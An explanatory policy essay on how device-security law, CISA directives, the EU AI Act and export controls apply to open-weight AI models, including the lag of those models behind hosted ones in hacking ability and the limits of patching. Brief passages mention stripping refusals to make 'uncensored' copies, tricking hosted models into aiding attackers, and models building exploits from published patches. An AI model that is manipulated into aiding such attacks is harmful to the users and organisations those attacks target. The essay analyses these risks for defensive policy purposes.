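### Britain's duty to tell the buyer

Britain's rules for consumer devices came into force on 29 April 2024, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. They ban universal default passwords. Each device must have its own password or let the owner choose one, and the maker can't number the passwords in sequence or base them on public information. A device that follows these rules should be safe from the original Mirai's method of trying factory logins.

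Makers also have to publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and the date until which they will supply security updates. They can extend the support period but can't shorten it. Breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The British rules set no minimum support period, so a company can offer a short one as long as it discloses this. Publishing the date helps buyers who compare cameras and are willing to pay more for longer support, but it does less for the people an infected camera attacks, who had no part in choosing it. Cameras sold before April 2024 can also keep their shared passwords.

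### America's order to remove old equipment

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-02, a directive ordering US federal civilian agencies to get rid of unsupported edge devices. Edge devices sit at the boundary between an organisation's network and the internet, and the FBI and its partners give firewalls, routers and VPN gateways as examples. Agencies had to update supported devices immediately. Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) gives the later deadlines, shown here with their months.

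| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 3 months (May 2026) | Find which of their devices are on CISA's list of unsupported products |
| 12 months (February 2027) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then |
| 18 months (August 2027) | Remove all the other unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| 24 months (February 2028) | Have a continuing process for finding such devices |

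In 2025, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls after attackers exploited two flaws. CISA's new directive applies even without an attack, and it covers devices already in use, which the European and British rules mostly exclude. The government can require this because it is ordering its own agencies and can pay for the replacements.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the directive also applies to some contractors, because it covers network hardware and services that companies manage for agencies. It doesn't apply to households, private hospitals or small firms like those whose routers Volt Typhoon used. They can't easily follow it voluntarily either, because CISA has not published its list.

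### How the EU treats open-weight models

The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Developers must normally write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

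Articles 53 and 54 of the EU AI Act exempt developers of open models from preparing technical documentation, giving information to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Commission guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that limit use to research or shut out companies with many users. Meta's Llama 2 licence, which required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission, would probably not qualify.

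These exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it as a misuser might, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

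A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can come well before release, which matters most for open-weight models because, as recital 112 notes, the measures needed to comply may be harder to carry out once a model is public.

### Can the Commission recall a published model?

Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may discuss the problem with the developer first, and it can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the power began on 2 August 2026.

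Suppose the Commission asked for the recall of a model that people had been downloading for a year.

| Where the copies are | What the developer could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own download page | Delete the files | Nothing on that page |
| Other people's pages on sites such as Hugging Face | Ask the site to remove them | Altered or renamed versions that the site doesn't recognise |
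| Companies that run the model for customers | Ask them to stop | Services that refuse |
| Businesses that run it themselves | Issue a warning and a corrected version | Copies whose users miss the warning or prefer the old version |
| Private computers | Issue a warning | Every copy that its holder wants to keep |

The developer could delete its own files within minutes, and the larger hosting companies would probably cooperate. It would mostly have to ask everyone else to delete their copies voluntarily, since even a strict licence like Llama 2's may not help against someone who has kept to its terms.

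It isn't clear whether these efforts would count as a recall. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure *aiming* to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled, but it doesn't separately define the recall of a model. If the Commission applied the same wording to models, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies stayed in use. No developer could comply with a stricter reading that required the recall to succeed.

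Article 93 also applies only to providers, the Act's term for developers that put models on the market. Someone who alters a published model can become a provider, but the Commission's guidelines generally require the alteration to use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a person who publishes an "uncensored" copy will usually fall outside Article 93, even though that copy may be the one that most worries the Commission.

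The Commission's power is more useful before many people have downloaded a model. If a developer first offered a model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, the Commission could ask it to keep them private. It could also ask a developer to stop distributing a model that few people had yet downloaded.

### From monitoring to export controls

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Officials would collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed thresholds and keep the ability to restrict models later.

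The evidence at the time gave little support for a ban. NTIA found the added risk unclear for both hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It judged that no existing model, open or hosted, helped with such weapons more than the internet did. That judgement is more than two years old, and NTIA expected the risks to change.

If monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, however, officials can use the evidence only to restrict the next one.

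In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful AI models, but exempted weights that a developer had published. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration was not enforcing the controls.

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either of two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*), while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

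Lawfare calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model, which fits McGuire's account if the earlier rule was never enforced. The legal basis is uncertain. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it an open question whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

The day after the order, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. The Commerce Department had shut off two American models worldwide with one letter, but no such order could shut off GLM-5.2 once people had downloaded it.

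By August, some US officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for alleged copying from American ones. An article in Tech Policy Press describes these suggestions and opposes a ban, but argues that open-weight developers, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. In practice, American policy on published weights still seems close to what NTIA recommended, although the June order makes future policy harder to predict.

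### Where export controls can work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. US export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so one such point is the developer's decision to publish. Others are the advanced chips needed to train a model and the companies that rent out computers to run it.

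Controlling publication also has drawbacks. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States.

Foreign developers are a further difficulty. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models. Although this is only one service, the figure suggests that many users would have alternatives if American companies stopped publishing their models. According to another Just Security article, export controls may gain time but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI when open-weight models and the people adapting them are spread around the world.

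Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* describes a surprise Chinese proposal for new export controls. She reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, although it isn't doing so now. Such controls could stop only future releases.

An American licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

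Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to firms that provide access to models. These firms have names, addresses and customers, so a government can make them stop running a particular model.

### Could device law work for models?

Parts of the current rules could be applied to open-weight models. A law could require developers to publish corrected versions of a model for five years, which would help a company whose email assistant is open to prompt injection. A government could also order its own agencies to stop using a faulty model, much as CISA did with old firewalls.

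Both measures depend on the holder wanting a safer product or having to obey an order. Someone who wanted to misuse the product would ignore the updates. The Cyber Resilience Act also lets companies keep public archives of old software if they warn users about the risks. Such an archive is reasonable for an old word processor, but keeping a model that helps people make weapons publicly available would defeat the purpose of replacing it.

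From December 2027, device law will also bar makers from selling products in the EU with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. A maker that misses a vulnerability still has years to send out a fix. The developer of an open-weight model can't make people who want to misuse it install a fix, so testing before release matters more, even though a test can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent.

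This doesn't settle how strict the conditions for release should be. *Responsibility follows control* accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open-weight releases, but it would block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Rules on use might be enough for a model that gives bad medical advice, because clinics and app makers have to obey the law. Such rules are much less likely to stop someone who plans to commit a serious crime with a model on a private computer.

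## What protects people when neither the device nor the model can be patched?

Developers who can patch a product can leave some security work until after release. When nobody can patch it, more of that work has to happen before release, and the rest falls to the people responsible for whatever an attacker might target. Developers of AI models have to be more careful about which weights they publish, and everyone else has to prepare for how people may use them.

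In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI list four things to weigh before publishing a model: where people will run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. They would set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer can't add controls after release.

### The adaptation period

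A new ability usually appears first in a hosted model, and open-weight models match it some months later. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She thinks using it well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

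Governments have had some success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, this took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and enforcement was possible partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Published model weights, by contrast, are files that anyone can copy.

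In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) see adaptation as a complement to controls on models. They look for ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for example, police can arrest the gang, a hospital can patch its computers, and backups can restore the files if both fail.

An adaptation period isn't guaranteed, and there is none if a developer publishes the weights of the world's most capable model. A cautious developer can't extend the period alone, because it ends when anyone publishes a comparable model.

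In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their best hacking models. Two weeks is long enough for a maker to write some patches, but rarely long enough for its customers to install them.

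### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index of general ability. In *Open-weight models*, it estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. It reported a difference of 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of around three months.

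Hacking ability is more relevant to old devices. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older hosted ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested them on 70 short tasks, from beginner exercises to expert problems, and on simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these attacks takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

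On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. In the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. That range describes only the best open-weight model, because DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the 32-step network than a hosted model seven months older.

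| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
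| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the long end of AISI's range, and the two organisations use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the general lag by almost half. But it also notes that outside companies sometimes run open-weight models badly, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

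AISI warns that its results cover only hacking, not other abilities. It also doesn't claim that open-weight models will match the newest hosted ones in four to seven months. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in April 2026. AISI also reports that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Open-weight developers may need longer to match a jump than to keep up with steady progress.

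### A worked example

Suppose a hosted model becomes able to find and exploit software flaws in month 0, and open-weight models match it between months 4 and 7. Defenders can use the hosted model from the start.

Suppose a product has a flaw and its maker still supports it. If defenders take a month to find and check the flaw, the maker takes two weeks to write a patch, and a customer takes 43 days to install it (the median in Verizon's data), the customer is protected from that flaw around month 3, before any open-weight model can exploit it. But if the defenders are too busy to report the flaw until month 5, the customer finishes installing the patch around month 7.

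Old equipment takes much longer to remove. CISA's directive on unsupported edge devices gives US agencies 12 to 18 months to remove them. The table assumes that this period also starts in month 0, a household keeps its router for another five years, and a hospital keeps its scanner for another ten.

| Target | When the flaw is gone | Time open to attack with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Supported software, flaw reported in month 1 | Month 3 | None |
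| Supported software, flaw reported in month 5 | Month 7 | Up to 3 months |
| Unsupported equipment in a US agency | Months 12 to 18 | 5 to 14 months |
| Unsupported household router | Month 60 | 53 to 56 months |
| Hospital scanner that nobody can update | Month 120 | 113 to 116 months |

A longer lag before open-weight models catch up would help agencies far more than households. If the lag were 12 months, the agencies would be at risk for six months at most, but the router would still be at risk for four years.

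The agencies are slightly better off in reality because CISA issued its directive in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If April 2026 is month 0, open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The agencies' deadlines fall in February and August 2027, 3 to 12 months after that.

It isn't clear whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview. Z.ai's published score for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, was higher than those of two newer hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3, released in August, as equal to the best hosted models of six to seven months earlier, which means early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

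### Assumptions that could fail

The example assumes that open-weight developers catch up on their own. They could catch up faster by training on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was partly distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If someone stole a hosted model's weights and published them, the adaptation period would end that day.

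Some defenders also start later than month 0. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. A small router maker had to wait. Attackers may not have to wait for open weights if they can trick a hosted model into helping them.

AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, so real networks may resist attacks better than its results suggest. But cost is unlikely to deter many attackers. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the hosted models they resembled.

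For many old devices, the adaptation period hardly matters because attackers can already get in without a new model, for example by trying default passwords or exploiting a 13-year-old flaw in a Linksys router. A better model mainly adds danger for old products that seemed safe because no one had bothered to look for their flaws. A rare factory controller, for example, may never have been worth a skilled attacker's time, but using a model to search it for flaws could be worth a few dollars.

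### How many of the flaws found by Mythos did anyone fix?

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use the adaptation period. By late May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 23,019 possible flaws to check. Anthropic and six outside security firms had examined 1,752 that the model rated as serious. Over 90% were real, and 62.4% were real and as serious as the model had rated them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.

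Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures from May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that Anthropic knows someone has patched | 97 | 629 |
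| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between those dates, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog may be smaller, since Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch and some of its reports will be wrong.

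Maintainers can patch flaws quickly once they start. The Indian Express reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, although that average probably excludes flaws not yet patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the number of people available to check reports and to write and deploy patches.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. The 217 comes from a separate Anthropic list of individual flaws that seems to be incomplete, since VulnCheck's own search found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public records and Anthropic's other count has 629 patches. The 37,966 includes thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone, so maintainers could not have fixed them.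 The 12% in the table is a fairer measure of the maintainers' progress, though it is still low.

VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the quality of reports. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. Checking each wrong report takes time that a volunteer could have spent on a real flaw.

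VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but attackers would also have exploited few of the flaws if the project got them fixed before attackers learned of them. Anthropic's list marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. VulnCheck thinks other people are finding the same flaws before anyone deals with them, in which case attackers could find them too.

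### Patches that help attackers

A patch also shows attackers what was wrong, a risk the worked example leaves out, and models have made it easier to turn that information into an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and, without the source code, from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows.

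An open-weight model can also build attacks from published fixes. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. Firefox updates itself, so most users are at risk only until the next update arrives.

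Users of an unsupported product are at risk for as long as they keep it. Windows 10 and Windows 11 share a lot of code, so a patch for Windows 11 may reveal a flaw that remains on Windows 10 computers no longer getting updates. As companies use AI to patch their current products faster, attackers will learn more about flaws in the old ones. Companies can't avoid this by holding back patches, since that would leave their current customers unprotected.

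Organisations also have more patches to install. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Many organisations were already falling behind when there were far fewer patches.

### Flaws in products that nobody supports

There seems to be no public count of how many flaws found by AI are in unsupported products. Anthropic's figures cover open-source projects, and a project can release a patch that never reaches the devices containing its code.

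This could happen with a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, open-source software that billions of devices use to keep their connections private. The flaw would let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to the device. The wolfSSL developers fixed it, so it probably counts as patched. But as with the Ripple20 flaws, the fix doesn't protect a camera whose maker no longer updates its firmware.

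Some defences work without a patch, even when nobody knows which flaw an attacker will use. Besides isolating old devices, an organisation can give each account and machine only the access it needs and keep backups where an intruder can't reach them.

### Have attackers used open-weight models?

The clearest evidence is a report by Bengio and colleagues that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Software patches cannot protect the children in these images.

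The evidence about hacking is more limited. The attack on Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own unpublished models, and the attacks on Firefox were a research test.

A lack of public cases doesn't mean that none have happened. Developers don't see what people do with a model on their own computers, and investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used one.

### Could defenders come out ahead?

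Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months.

A program has a limited number of flaws, and a model of a given ability can find only some of them. If Mozilla fixes everything a model can find before attackers get an equally good model, the attackers will find very little. Anthropic likewise expects models to catch most mistakes before developers ship a product, although it warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

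Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the results to better models and better methods of directing them and filtering out mistaken reports. Mozilla also has a full-time security team and a browser that updates itself. Most open-source projects lack that staff and don't control their users' copies, and their record so far is much closer to Anthropic's 12%.

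Models could still help repair old products. Writing a fix for abandoned firmware is slow partly because engineers may not have the source code, and Mythos Preview's results on Windows suggest that models are getting good at working without it. A model could also translate an old program into a modern programming language that prevents some common mistakes. A volunteer or government agency might then afford a repair that the original maker would never pay for.

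This would solve only part of the problem. Someone would still have to test the new firmware on the right device and get it to owners who may not know they need it. Some devices accept only firmware their maker has approved. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn believes that advanced models can find and fix flaws fast enough, but that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will make better use of open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thinks a system built to stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's argument fits software that updates itself, such as a browser, but the critic is right about a hospital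 with old scanners.

### Biology

The human body can't be patched or replaced. If an open-weight model could help someone make a dangerous virus, defenders would have to stop that person from getting the materials, detect the outbreak early, or protect people with vaccines and treatments.

The measured lag in hacking can't be used to estimate how long public health agencies would have to prepare for a biological attack. The time would also help them less than it helps software developers. Mozilla could ask a model to find the flaws in Firefox and then fix them, but public health agencies can't make a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet when they don't know what an attacker will choose.

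The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that misuse of a model on local hardware goes unseen. The physical work, however, is easier to observe. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genes of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The Centre for Future Generations recommends stricter screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

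Screening works whichever model the customer used, and an "uncensored" model is no better at getting past it than any other equally capable model. But a customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, or split an order into pieces that look harmless. Screening therefore protects people much better if every supplier does it and suppliers can compare suspicious orders.

Detection and vaccines limit an outbreak but don't prevent it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was very fast for a vaccine, and most of the world waited longer for a dose. A software company, by contrast, can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. Governments can shorten the wait for a vaccine by paying for factories and testing laboratories in advance, but these take years to build.

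The decision to publish a model therefore matters more in biology than in hacking. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which seems to help, but it can't rely on the targets being repaired a few months later. If a model has a dangerous biological ability, delaying its release by four or seven months would achieve little unless screening and outbreak detection had improved by then.
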